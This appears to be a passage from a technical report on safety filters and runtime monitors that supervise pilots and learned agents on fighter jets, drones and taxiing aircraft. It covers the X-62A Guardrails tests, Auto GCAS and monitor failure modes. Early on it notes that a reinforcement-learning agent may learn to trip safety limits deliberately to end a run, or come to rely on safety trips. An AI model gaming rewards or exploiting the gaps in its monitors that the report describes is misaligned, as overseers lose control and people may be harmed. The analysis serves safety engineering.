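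The agents that did best overall trained without any protection and lost reward whenever they broke a safety limit. A robot that learns in the real world can't be trained this way, because breaking a limit can destroy it. Fighter agents learn in simulators, where a crash does no damage, so their designers can usually let them make the mistake and penalise it. Hobbs and colleagues suggested a similar approach for Have Leash, in which a safety trip ends the training run. An agent that loses all further reward when it trips has an incentive to stay clear of the limits, as long as the rewards it gives up are positive. If they are mostly negative, ending the run early can give the best available score, and the agent may learn to trip on purpose. Hamilton and colleagues added a constant to the pendulum's reward to avoid this.

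There is still a case for training with a filter if the agent will later fly with one. The filter changes how the aircraft responds near a limit, and an agent that has never trained with it may react badly when its commands have no effect. Have Leash would have flown one network trained with the filter and another trained without it. The plan also assumed PPO, the algorithm in the table, so the comparison would have been a useful test of whether dependence on the filter carries over to aircraft. The evidence so far comes from small networks on fairly simple tasks. It shows that dependence can happen, but not how common it would be in a fighter.

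Engineers can check in the simulator, without a flight, whether an agent relies on the safety trips. They run each new version with the trips switched off, count how often it breaks a limit, and compare the count with the previous version's. A sharp rise means the new agent relies more on the trips, even if it wins more fights and has never set one off in the air.

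## A safety filter tested on the X-62A in 2024

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. As the aircraft nears a limit, the filter mixes in more and more of a backup manoeuvre, then withdraws it as the aircraft moves away. Unlike a safety trip, it does not disconnect the pilot or agent, so the aircraft can fly along the edge of its permitted airspace for some time without ending the test. As far as the team knows, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

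### Limits and recoverable states

The filter needs a model of the aircraft, a backup manoeuvre and a safety function for each limit. The safety function, h, is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit itself. For a minimum height it is simply:

h = height − minimum height

For a maximum height, h is the limit minus the aircraft's height. For a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace, h starts as the distance to the boundary, which the filter converts into the time left before the aircraft would reach it. When several limits apply, the filter uses the smallest h. The values must be scaled first, because 500 feet and 3 seconds can't be compared directly.

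An aircraft can have a positive h and still be unable to stay within its limits. Pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second takes about 340 metres of height, so an aircraft in that dive 300 metres above the floor can no longer avoid going below it. Control engineers call a set of states control invariant if some controller, using only commands the aircraft can carry out, can keep the aircraft in the set forever. The states that meet the limits rarely form such a set. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest control invariant set within the limits the viability kernel. It contains every state from which recovery is possible, and is usually too hard to compute for an aircraft.

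A control barrier function is a safety function that some available command can always keep from falling too fast. In its simplest form, the condition is:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a chosen constant. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the floor may descend at up to 100 metres per second. At 100 metres the limit is 10 metres per second, and at the floor the aircraft may not descend at all. *Control Barrier Functions (2019)*, an overview of the theory, treats this condition as the safety counterpart of the conditions that engineers use to prove stability. The usual filter searches for the command that meets the condition and is closest to the desired one.

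There may be no such command. With α at 0.5 per second, the condition would let an aircraft 250 metres above the floor descend at 125 metres per second. To keep meeting the condition, the aircraft would then have to slow its descent by 62.5 metres per second every second, which requires a load factor of more than 7. If the limit is 4 g, no permitted command meets the condition.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

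Guardrails avoids this problem by checking whether one particular recovery would work. The designers choose a backup manoeuvre and a small backup set, a group of states inside the limits where the manoeuvre can keep the aircraft indefinitely. In flight, the filter simulates the manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state for a fixed number of seconds and calculates what may be called the recovery margin:

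recovery margin = the smaller of (lowest h along the simulated path, backup-set function at its end)

The backup-set function is positive inside the backup set, so a margin of zero or more means that the aircraft could start the manoeuvre now, stay within every limit and finish somewhere safe. For the aircraft in the 30-degree dive, the margin is about 160 metres at a height of 500 metres above the floor, and about −40 metres at a height of 300 metres.

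Checking all the limits along one path also addresses Rowanhill and colleagues' concern that combined constraints might each require a different command. If the margin is positive, a single manoeuvre satisfies every limit, at least in the model.

This test is stricter than necessary because it considers only one manoeuvre. Suppose an aircraft at 200 metres per second is flying straight at a geofence 3 kilometres away. A level turn at 45 degrees of bank has a radius of 4.1 kilometres and would cross the fence, while a turn at 60 degrees has a radius of 2.4 kilometres and would probably avoid it. A filter whose backup manoeuvre is the 45-degree turn would class this state as unrecoverable, so a gentler backup makes the filter act earlier.

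### Blending the commands

The filter then combines the desired command, from a pilot or an agent, with the command that the backup manoeuvre would give at that moment:

u = (1 − λ) × u_desired + λ × u_backup

λ = e^(−β × max(0, recovery margin))

λ is the backup's share of control, from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly λ grows near a limit. In an invented example, β is 0.01 per metre, an agent commands a load factor of 0.5 to lower the nose, and the backup commands 2.5 to raise it. With a margin of 50 metres, λ is e^(−0.01 × 50) = 0.607, so the blended load factor is 0.393 × 0.5 + 0.607 × 2.5 = 1.71.

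| Recovery margin (metres) | Backup's share (λ) | Blended load factor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 0.223 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.607 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.50 |

If neither request changed, the blend would reach 1 g, enough to hold level flight, at a margin of 139 metres. If the agent keeps making the same request, it and the backup can therefore balance each other some way short of the limit. In reality the backup's request changes as the aircraft levels out, so the balance keeps shifting.

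Blending needs little computing power. The model describes the aircraft with eight numbers, so simulating the backup path means solving eight equations. A filter that searches for the best command must also calculate how the path would change with each of those numbers, which brings the total to 72 equations, according to van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*. They add that certification rules may exclude solving a large optimisation problem in flight.

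The method came from work on drones. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) ran it on a 10-gram microcontroller, where each calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds. A pilot flew the drone at a virtual wall at 104 kilometres per hour and kept pushing it forward, but the filter stopped it 1.7 metres short. In another test, the pilot sent no commands after the drone reached 70 metres. It fell at up to 60 kilometres per hour before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

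The backup manoeuvre stopped the drone and, if it was too close to the wall, also backed it away. Otherwise, a drone hovering right at the limit would have kept λ near 1 and left the pilot unable to fly off. Blending weakens every part of the desired command equally, so a pilot who wants to fly quickly along a wall loses some control over that harmless motion too.

### The two theorems

Singletary and colleagues' first theorem covers only the backup manoeuvre. If the aircraft starts with a recovery margin of zero or more and flies the backup, it stays within its limits forever and the margin never becomes negative. The theorem assumes that the backup set lies inside the limits and that the manoeuvre can hold the aircraft there. It also assumes that the safety functions and the backup's commands are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes.

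The second theorem extends the guarantee to the blend. If the margin starts at zero or more, it will never become negative, whatever the pilot or agent requests. This is because the margin changes continuously, so it would have to reach zero before becoming negative. At zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies the pure backup manoeuvre, which by the first theorem prevents this.

The desired command must also vary continuously with the aircraft's state, though it may jump at separate moments in time. It can come from a person or a network, and it need not be sensible.

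The proof therefore depends entirely on the backup at the moment the margin reaches zero. Earlier blended commands may still steer the aircraft towards the limit, as the 0.51 and 0.60 in the table would. At zero margin, there is no room for the real aircraft to recover less well than the model predicted.

### Turning back at constant height

The backup manoeuvre on the X-62A was a coordinated 180-degree turn at constant height. Holding height avoided both the floor and the ceiling, and reversing course took the aircraft away from the geofence. The filter turned the aircraft left or right, whichever way was shorter. The backup held a fixed bank angle for most of the turn, then reduced it as the aircraft approached its new heading. It adjusted the load factor to correct errors in height and pitch.

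The turning equations fix the load factor and radius once the designers have chosen a bank angle. At 200 metres per second:

| Bank | Load factor | Turn radius (kilometres) | Time to turn 180 degrees (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.41 | 4.1 | 64 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 2.4 | 37 |
| 75° | 3.86 | 1.1 | 17 |

With a limit of 4 g, a bank angle of 75 degrees is close to the steepest possible in a level turn. A shallower turn is more comfortable but uses several times as much airspace. The designers tuned the manoeuvre using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt.

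Singletary and colleagues do not publish the exact controller, and their example of a backup set requires only that the aircraft has completed its turn. Taken literally, this condition is too weak for the first theorem, because an aircraft could complete the turn while diving through the floor. Van Wijk and colleagues define a stricter set for the same aircraft model. The bank, pitch, height, roll rate and load factor must match a steady turn, and the centre of the circle must be more than one turning radius from the fence. They prove that an aircraft in this set can circle forever without crossing the fence. The flown filter may have used equally strict conditions, but the published description is not detailed enough to check.

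### Pushing against the limits

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team completed 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. A human pilot supplied the commands and was often instructed to break the limits. The team reports a 100% success rate.

The load-factor test had limits of 0.2 and 4 g, partly to spare the pilot and partly to avoid setting off the aircraft's safety trips. The filter changed any request outside this range to the nearest limit instead of using the blend, because in the model a command within the limits always keeps the load factor within them. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g.

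For the height test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The backup's share remained below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control. That share fell quickly to zero when the pilot lowered the nose away from the ceiling.

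In the first geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but the backup's share stayed close to 1, so the pilot had almost no influence on the aircraft.

Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot descended towards the fence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the fence and the floor together. The filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g. The test ended when a pilot took over, which may have been planned, since Singletary and colleagues give no other reason for the takeover.

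With all three limits active, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to avoid the fence. The pilot regained control by turning away, then rolled 75 degrees the other way and flew at the fence again with the nose down. As the aircraft reached the floor, the pilot pulled hard to climb. The filter allowed the climb but capped it at 4 g and kept the aircraft from crossing the fence. Another test repeated such manoeuvres for ten minutes.

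Deliberate attacks reveal more about a filter than ordinary flying, in which it might never have to act. The tests also kept the consequences of failure small by setting the floor about 5,000 metres above the desert, so an aircraft that broke through it would have had plenty of height left.

### Why a 100% success rate included faults

The measured load factor went past its limits by fractions of a g, in the load-factor test and again in the combined tests. "Success" therefore cannot mean that every quantity stayed within its limit at every moment. Singletary and colleagues trace the overshoot to the model, which treats the load factor as a simple lag:

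rate of change of load factor = (commanded − actual) / time constant

A quantity that follows this equation approaches the commanded value without passing it. A real aircraft, with its control surfaces, actuators and several layers of control laws, can overshoot the target before settling. If the overshoot were 5% of the change, a step from 1 to 4 g would peak at 4.15 g. The team suggests setting the command limit slightly inside the true limit, or using a better model of the actuators.

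The oscillation had another cause, a delay in the correction. As the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down for a while. Each small descent raised the backup's share, and the backup lifted the nose. The margin then grew, the share fell and the pilot's push took effect again. Every correction came late because the load factor has to change the pitch, and the pitch has to change the climb rate, before the height responds.

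The oscillation can be worse than it was in flight. In a simulation of the same aircraft model, van Wijk and colleagues had one controller steer persistently toward a geofence while a blended filter held it back. The aircraft did not cross the geofence, but the backup's share jumped between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rolled violently from side to side. Their alternative calculates the smallest share of the backup that still meets the safety conditions. It removed the oscillation in simulation with a moderate amount of computation, solving 24 equations instead of 72.

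The jet's behaviour shows that a blend can oscillate when two commands keep opposing each other. The earlier drone work had suggested the opposite, but its comparison of the two kinds of filter used a simulated pendulum and is less relevant here. In that comparison, Singletary and colleagues found that the optimising filter oscillated near the limit and the blend did not, which they attributed to numerical problems in the optimisation.

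A stronger blend, in which the backup takes almost complete control sooner, would reduce the bouncing. The team decided against it because they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. That reason is weaker for an agent, since only a human pilot needs to feel in charge, but a stronger blend would still restrict what the agent could do near the limits.

The filter also began to act fairly far from the floor, partly because the exponential never reaches zero. With β at 0.01 per metre, the backup has a 5% share at a margin of 300 metres. Raising β to 0.05 would reduce that distance to 60 metres but make the takeover more sudden. A gentle backup manoeuvre also makes the filter act earlier because it needs more room. A more vigorous one would let the pilot fly closer to the floor before the filter intervened.

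In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. This fault has the most serious implications, but Singletary and colleagues mention it only briefly. The filter did not control airspeed, and its model had no equation for it. Pulling 4 g at a given speed produces about 16 times as much drag from lift as level flight, and climbing slows the aircraft further. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent the speed loss.

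Losing speed can leave an aircraft unable to fly the recovery, because a wing's maximum lift falls with the square of the speed. An aircraft that can pull at most 4 g at 140 metres per second can pull only 2 g at 99. If the backup turn needs 3.86 g, a simulation that assumes constant speed may show a safe recovery that the aircraft can no longer fly. The team gives no speeds, so it is unclear how close any test came to this.

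### When the aircraft differs from the model

Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model, which ignores wind, angle of attack and changes in speed. They reply that engineers routinely design flight controls with simplified models, and that existing theory shows when safety in a simple model carries over to a complex machine.

One of the works they cite is by Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*. There, a simple model chooses a safe velocity and a separate controller makes the robot follow it. Molnar and colleagues prove that the real robot stays safe if:

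rate at which tracking errors die away > α

As before, α sets how fast the robot may approach a limit. The robot must also start far enough from the limit to absorb its initial tracking error. In a simulation of a vehicle steering around two obstacles, α values of 0.1 and 0.2 per second kept the vehicle clear of them, but 0.5 and 1 did not. With delays, disturbances or modelling errors, the proof guarantees only that the robot stays within a larger region, so it may cross the original limit by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. The load-factor overshoots are consistent with this weaker guarantee.

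The reply makes it plausible that the filter works on the real X-62A, but does not prove it. Singletary and colleagues publish neither the rate at which the jet's tracking errors decay nor a bound on how far it could cross a limit. Their filter also blends commands without setting an α, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Even for simpler machines, engineers often don't know the decay rate and tune α by hand, as Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) note in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*. Shen and colleagues instead estimated the rate from data on a robot arm and obtained a safety condition that holds with a stated probability.

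*Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) treats the problem more generally. It divides a machine into slow parts, such as the position of an arm, and fast parts, such as its motors. Safety in a model of the slow parts carries over to the whole machine if the fast parts settle quickly enough and the safety condition includes some extra margin. For example, at a minimum height the aircraft would have to be climbing at a set rate, not just holding level. The load-factor limiter on the X-62A had no such margin, since it allowed a command of exactly 4 g.

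Errors in the model also accumulate along the simulated path. A 20-metre-per-second wind that the model omits could carry the aircraft 640 metres towards the geofence during the first 90 degrees of a 45-degree-bank turn. The filter recalculates the path during flight, so it will detect the drift. But if the aircraft is already flying the full backup at zero margin, the filter cannot issue a stronger command.

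Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, two of whom also worked on Guardrails, state plainly that such errors can invalidate safety. Their remedy is to calculate how far the real path could stray and to count a state as recoverable only if the aircraft would stay safe anyway. When the model's error has a constant size, their bound becomes:

largest deviation = error × (e^(L × time) − 1) / L

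L measures how strongly nearby paths spread apart. With an error of 1 metre per second and L at 0.05 per second, the bound is 13 metres after 10 seconds and 382 metres after 60. A turn that takes a minute therefore needs a far larger allowance than a short pull-up. The method also requires known ranges for the aircraft's uncertain properties and a backup manoeuvre that works across all those ranges.

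van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, similarly surround the predicted path with a tube that widens over time. So far, both methods have been demonstrated only in simulation, on a quadrotor, a spacecraft and a simple moving mass. On the X-62A, the early intervention that looked overcautious may have provided some of the missing allowance. Nobody had calculated its size, however, so it cannot support a guarantee.

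### What carries over to learned agents

The introduction to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes the filter as supervising both human pilots and AI controllers, but a human supplied the commands in every flight test. Mathematically, the filter gives a retrained network the same protection as a test pilot if the assumptions of the paper's second theorem hold.

The continuity assumption is probably a minor obstacle. The agent that Pope and colleagues built for AlphaDogfight chose between policies ten times a second, so its commands could jump as the fight changed. As a function of time, though, those commands were a series of steps, which the theorem allows. The filter's timing matters more, because the theorem assumes that λ changes continuously, while a real computer updates it at intervals.

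An agent could also make the filter behave worse while the theorem still holds. Near a limit, the rapid command reversals of some trained networks would combine with the changes in the backup's share, and the gentle bouncing the pilot felt could become faster and rougher. The simulation by van Wijk and colleagues gives reason for concern, although it used a conventional controller. Testing several networks that differ in smoothness would show whether this happens.

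The flown filter was also designed for a narrower range of flying than some agents use. Its backup manoeuvre assumed the aircraft was upright, banked less than 90 degrees, but the missile-evasion agents of 2025 rolled inverted and pulled, or pushed to negative g. A lower limit of 0.2 g would have ruled out the push, and the published backup controller would not apply from an inverted start. A filter for such agents needs either a bank-angle limit, which would remove some of their best manoeuvres, or a backup that can first roll the aircraft upright.

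The 2024 tests also did not include a second aircraft. Singletary and colleagues list collision avoidance as future work and say that it would need an evasive backup manoeuvre. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* studies the problem in simulation, using a filter that optimises instead of blending. A dogfight is harder to handle than a geofence because the filter has to predict where the other aircraft will go.

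A retrained agent that flies slowly at a high angle of attack would also make the filter's predictions less accurate, because the model assumes constant speed and zero angle of attack.

The Test Pilot School tested its enhanced safety rules on the X-62A in April 2026. Neither Kohler nor Bennet (2026), in *Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test Programs*, connects those rules with Guardrails, so the flights are not evidence that this filter has supervised a learned agent in the air.

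## Automatic ground-collision avoidance and supervised neural networks

An automatic system has pulled F-16s away from the ground in ordinary service since 2014, giving it a much longer flight record than Guardrails. Like Guardrails, it has flown with human pilots at the controls. Evidence about supervised neural networks comes from slower machines: a taxiing aircraft, a Cessna avoiding traffic and drones in a cage.

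### Pulling up at the last moment

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, takes over when such a crash is imminent.

Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists the steps of ground-collision avoidance: predict the escape path, predict the threat, decide whether the aircraft needs to evade, and evade. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the F-16 version combines navigation data, the aircraft's performance and an onboard digital terrain map. It waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. The pilot does not have to act, but can override it.

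Like Guardrails, the system predicts the escape manoeuvre as well as the current flight path. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a popular kind of monitor can fail because it simulates only the untrusted controller and switches to a backup when that path becomes unsafe. Suppose such a monitor looks two seconds ahead while an agent dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. The aircraft loses 250 metres in two seconds, so the monitor first predicts a crash when the aircraft is 250 metres above the ground. Pulling out takes about 340 metres, including a one-second delay, so the aircraft still crashes. A monitor that simulates the pull-out would switch early enough to prevent this.

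Acting much earlier than necessary would also be a fault. Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, so they would have a reason to override a system that kept interrupting them.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. An earlier save is closer to what an aggressive agent might do. Air Force Magazine reports that the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack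 a split second before impact.

### What the saves can prove

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, but both are higher than the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The system was still in use in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* showed a technician servicing its components.

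These people would very probably have died without the system, so it clearly works in real emergencies. The laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98% of such deaths, but the saves alone cannot confirm that figure. Even if the system had succeeded the first 12 times it was needed, that would be weak evidence, because a system that fails 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

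A proper estimate would also need data on the crashes that the system failed to prevent, with their causes, and on its needless pull-ups. Lockheed Martin gives neither alongside its count of saves. The design suggests that the system could fail if a navigation error placed the aircraft over the wrong part of the terrain map, if the pilot overrode a recovery that was needed, or if the aircraft was too slow to pull 5 g. Needless pull-ups are also risky, since a sudden 5 g can injure an unprepared crew or send the aircraft towards another one above it.

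### From human pilots to agents

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats Auto GCAS as run time assurance in which the human pilot is the complex controller that nobody can fully verify. In principle, a neural network could replace the pilot, and the monitor, which contains no machine learning, would work as before.

But the record also depends on how rarely pilots need the system. As a rough estimate, if the 600 or so F-16s that first carried it each flew 200 times a year and took five years to produce 12 saves, pilots needed it about once in 50,000 flights. If it fails 2% of the times it is needed, as the 98% figure implies, it would fail to prevent a crash once in 2.5 million flights. An agent that triggered it on every flight would crash once in 50 flights. That rate of use is plausible for an agent early in its development, since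 Heron's agents at one stage crossed the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations.

An agent may also trigger the ground-collision avoidance system repeatedly. Unlike a pilot, who knows after an automatic pull-up that something went wrong, a frozen network learns nothing from the recovery. If the aircraft returns to much the same state, the network will send much the same command and the aircraft will dive again.

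Recovery takes longer from unusual attitudes. In a 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second, an inverted aircraft loses about 325 metres of altitude just rolling upright. Auto GCAS can allow for this by starting the recovery sooner, but errors in the predicted roll rate or speed matter more when the recovery is longer. Missile-evasion agents push to negative g and dive from bank angles that pilots would not choose. Pilots probably rarely do this near the ground, so the service record contains little evidence about recoveries from such attitudes.

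Auto GCAS can still be a reasonable choice for an aircraft flown by an agent, but engineers should test it from the states their agents actually reach.

### A network that steers on the ground

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace put a neural network under run-time assurance in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, with Boeing supplying the taxiing system. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and this estimate guided the steering. The safety system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it more than necessary.

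Three monitors made their own estimates of the same distance:

- one added up GPS velocity over time
- one found the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection
- one added up measurements of acceleration, for use when the other two were unavailable

A selector program used the monitor estimate with the highest confidence, and a second program then commanded normal speed, slow or halt. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs met those specifications.

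The slow command can greatly reduce how far the aircraft drifts sideways if it has to stop. For example, if the aircraft is heading 5 degrees off the centreline and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and drifts 2.2 metres sideways. From 5 metres per second, it drifts about half a metre. Slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft may not have to stop at all.

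The team deliberately trained the network badly to introduce faults. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not say how many runs or interventions there were, or whether the runs used a real aircraft or a simulator. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) fairly presents the work as a demonstration of how such technologies could ensure safety. It shows that the monitors can catch a gross fault that the designers had in mind, but a subtle, unexpected fault after retraining would be a harder test.

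Boeing has continued this line of work. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that the company and EASA demonstrated machine-learning taxi and runway-safety systems on a Cessna Caravan to work out what regulators should require.

### A network that avoids other aircraft

For the next task, which was in the air, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained a network to steer around one other aircraft and return to the original route. Its input was eight numbers, including the two aircraft's speeds and headings and the distance between them. They trained it for the equivalent of three years of flying in a simple two-dimensional simulator, and limited the simulated aircraft to turning at 3 degrees per second so that the real Caravan, which could turn at 5, would always be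 able to follow the planned path.

The system ran the network forward in the simple simulator and turned the result into 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, for the Caravan's existing autopilot to follow. It used waypoints because connecting the network's output directly to the aircraft's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations. The system could produce the whole plan in under 60 milliseconds.

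The network succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues considered the 2% failure rate too high for the network to work without a safety layer. However, in most of the failures the aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable, even with a safety layer. The Caravan flew live demonstrations near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021.

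Collins built the safety layer outlined in Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). When the other aircraft's radioed position set off an alert, the network and a conventional backup planner each produced a plan. The monitor predicted where both aircraft would go under each plan, checked whether they would stay far enough apart, and selected a plan. The demonstrations included encounters from several directions, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The flights are evidence that the arrangement can work, but Cofer does not report how often the monitor rejected the network's plan or how close the aircraft came, so they do not establish how reliable it is.

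The plan can also go out of date. It covers 400 seconds, but the network was trained on the assumption that the other aircraft would hold its course, and an aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second changes its heading by 90 degrees in half a minute. Collins dealt with this by replanning during the encounter. A wrong position report would be harder for Collins to handle because it would affect the network, the backup planner and the monitor together, much as a GPS failure could in the Have Leash design.

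Collins used a model checker, a program that mathematically searches a whole range of inputs for a violation instead of trying examples one by one, and found a failure that the 98% score could not reveal. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away when an oncoming aircraft was at the minimum permitted distance. This is a good reason to check the network as well as supervise it, and to repeat the check after retraining.

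### Networks and filters on laboratory drones

The drone tests of Dunlap and colleagues, in which a quadrotor copied the path of a simulated spacecraft, give the most detailed results, including some failures. A filter based on control barrier functions kept the spacecraft at least 10 metres from its target and limited its speed:

maximum speed = 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. At 50 metres the limit is 0.30 metres per second. A second filter, built for the quadrotor itself, kept it from hitting the cage or other drones.

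The networks had trained without any filter. To test the first filter properly, the team also replaced the network with a conventional controller that steered straight for a collision. They ran the main tests twice, first giving the controller and filter perfect simulated positions, then the quadrotor's measured position.

| Controller | Spacecraft filter | Positions used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
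| Network | Off | Simulated | Orbited the target as expected |
| Network | Off | Measured | Drifted towards the cage wall until the second filter stepped in |
| Collision course | On | Simulated | Simulated craft stopped at 10 metres, but the drone crossed the limit |
| Collision course | On | Measured | Both crossed the limit, then settled close to it |
| Network | On | Simulated | Filter often enforced the speed limit, and some points went uninspected |
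| Network | On | Measured | Drifted towards the wall until the second filter stepped in |

The filter prevented the collision, but once it used real measurements, it did not keep the craft outside the limit. Dunlap and colleagues recommend a version that allows for disturbances. Each metre of simulated distance was only 1.5 centimetres in the lab, so the quadrotor's small tracking errors looked large in the simulation. On a fighter, such an error would be dangerous even without this scaling.

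The network also behaved differently when it used measured positions. Its thrust commands became jittery as it reacted to noise, and its path bent towards the wall. The spacecraft filter had no rule about walls, so it could not have prevented a collision. The drone stayed intact because a separate filter, which used a model of the actual quadrotor, kept it from hitting the wall.

The tests also provide limited evidence about retraining, because the same spacecraft filter supervised three different networks without being redesigned. But two of these networks flew only with simulated positions, so only one tested the filter under realistic conditions. The team says the filter intervened "frequently" against that network but gives no count.

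### Whether the monitor can be simpler than the network

Conventional aviation software must do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers cannot show this for most networks, since running every line of a network's code in a test reveals almost nothing about what it has learned. With run time assurance, engineers verify the monitor and backup instead. Cofer therefore asks whether these can be made simpler to verify than the network, since otherwise engineers gain little from the approach.

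Hobbs and colleagues think a monitor is generally easier to verify because it can ignore how well the aircraft performs its task. The taxiing system partly supports this view. One of its monitors was a conventional vision program that did the same job as the network. The network is still needed because a monitor's accuracy may be too low for steering. An error of three metres makes for poor steering, but on a runway 45 metres wide, a monitor with that error can still stop the aircraft before the edge. The backup is also very simple, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

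The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can rely on one manoeuvre, because rolling upright and pulling up is the right response to almost any dive. But Lockheed Martin describes the system's algorithms as complex, and the research behind it took nearly three decades. That effort is easier to justify when one system can protect thousands of aircraft, or hundreds of versions of an agent, than when it protects a single network that never changes.

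Cofer's doubt applies most strongly to avoiding other aircraft. There the backup is a second planner rather than a single manoeuvre, and the monitor has to predict what the other aircraft will do. The Air Force already had Auto GCAS in service when its combined system for ground and air collisions was still only close to ready. Boeing's collision-avoidance network was small, with roughly 70,000 weights, and a model checker could analyse parts of its behaviour directly, so it isn't obvious that its safety layer was easier to verify than the network itself. The dogfighting agents had up to 8 million adjustable parameters, which makes checking the network directly much less practical and strengthens the case for supervision.

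Boeing's design made monitoring easier in one respect, because the network produced a complete plan before the aircraft followed it, and checking 20 waypoints is simpler than finding them. A dogfighting agent that sends 50 commands a second produces no plan in advance, so a monitor can only check whether the aircraft could still recover after the next command.

Simple monitors can also reduce performance. Miller and colleagues point out that a monitor which switches as soon as the aircraft might leave its recoverable states is safe but often takes over unnecessarily. They use reinforcement learning to find a better switching rule, which kept the untrusted controller in charge for longer in most of their simulated scenarios. They prove that the rule is safe under certain conditions, for a model with a finite number of states. Anyone using it on a real aircraft would have to show that the model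 was good enough, and would be relying on one learned system to supervise another.

Adding monitors brings back the problem of conflicting constraints. Shield AI is developing a system with several monitors for its autonomy software. Logan (2025) describes the system as modular and built to the industry standard for run time assurance. According to Cofer, the standard's developers hoped it would let manufacturers change a complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft.

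Whether that hope is realistic depends on what the monitors measure. A monitor that compares the aircraft's position with the runway edge does not depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining. But Cofer also lists monitors that check whether an input resembles the training data, or look for suspicious patterns of activity inside the network. Retraining changes the data, the patterns or both. The taxiing system used a monitor that checked inputs against the training data to decide when the aircraft could resume normal speed after an intervention. If that monitor were outdated, the aircraft might resume normal speed too early. A team that retrained the network every night could keep its GPS monitor, but would have to rebuild or recheck the training-data monitor each time.

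## Learned agents on the Gripen E, the F-16 and uncrewed fighters in 2025 and 2026

Only the X-62A has the safety trips that let engineers change an agent overnight. In 2025 and 2026, agents also flew the Gripen E, an F-16 from the ordinary fleet and uncrewed jets. Each of these aircraft has its own protections, but developers have published much less about them than about the X-62A's.

### Long-range combat on the Gripen E

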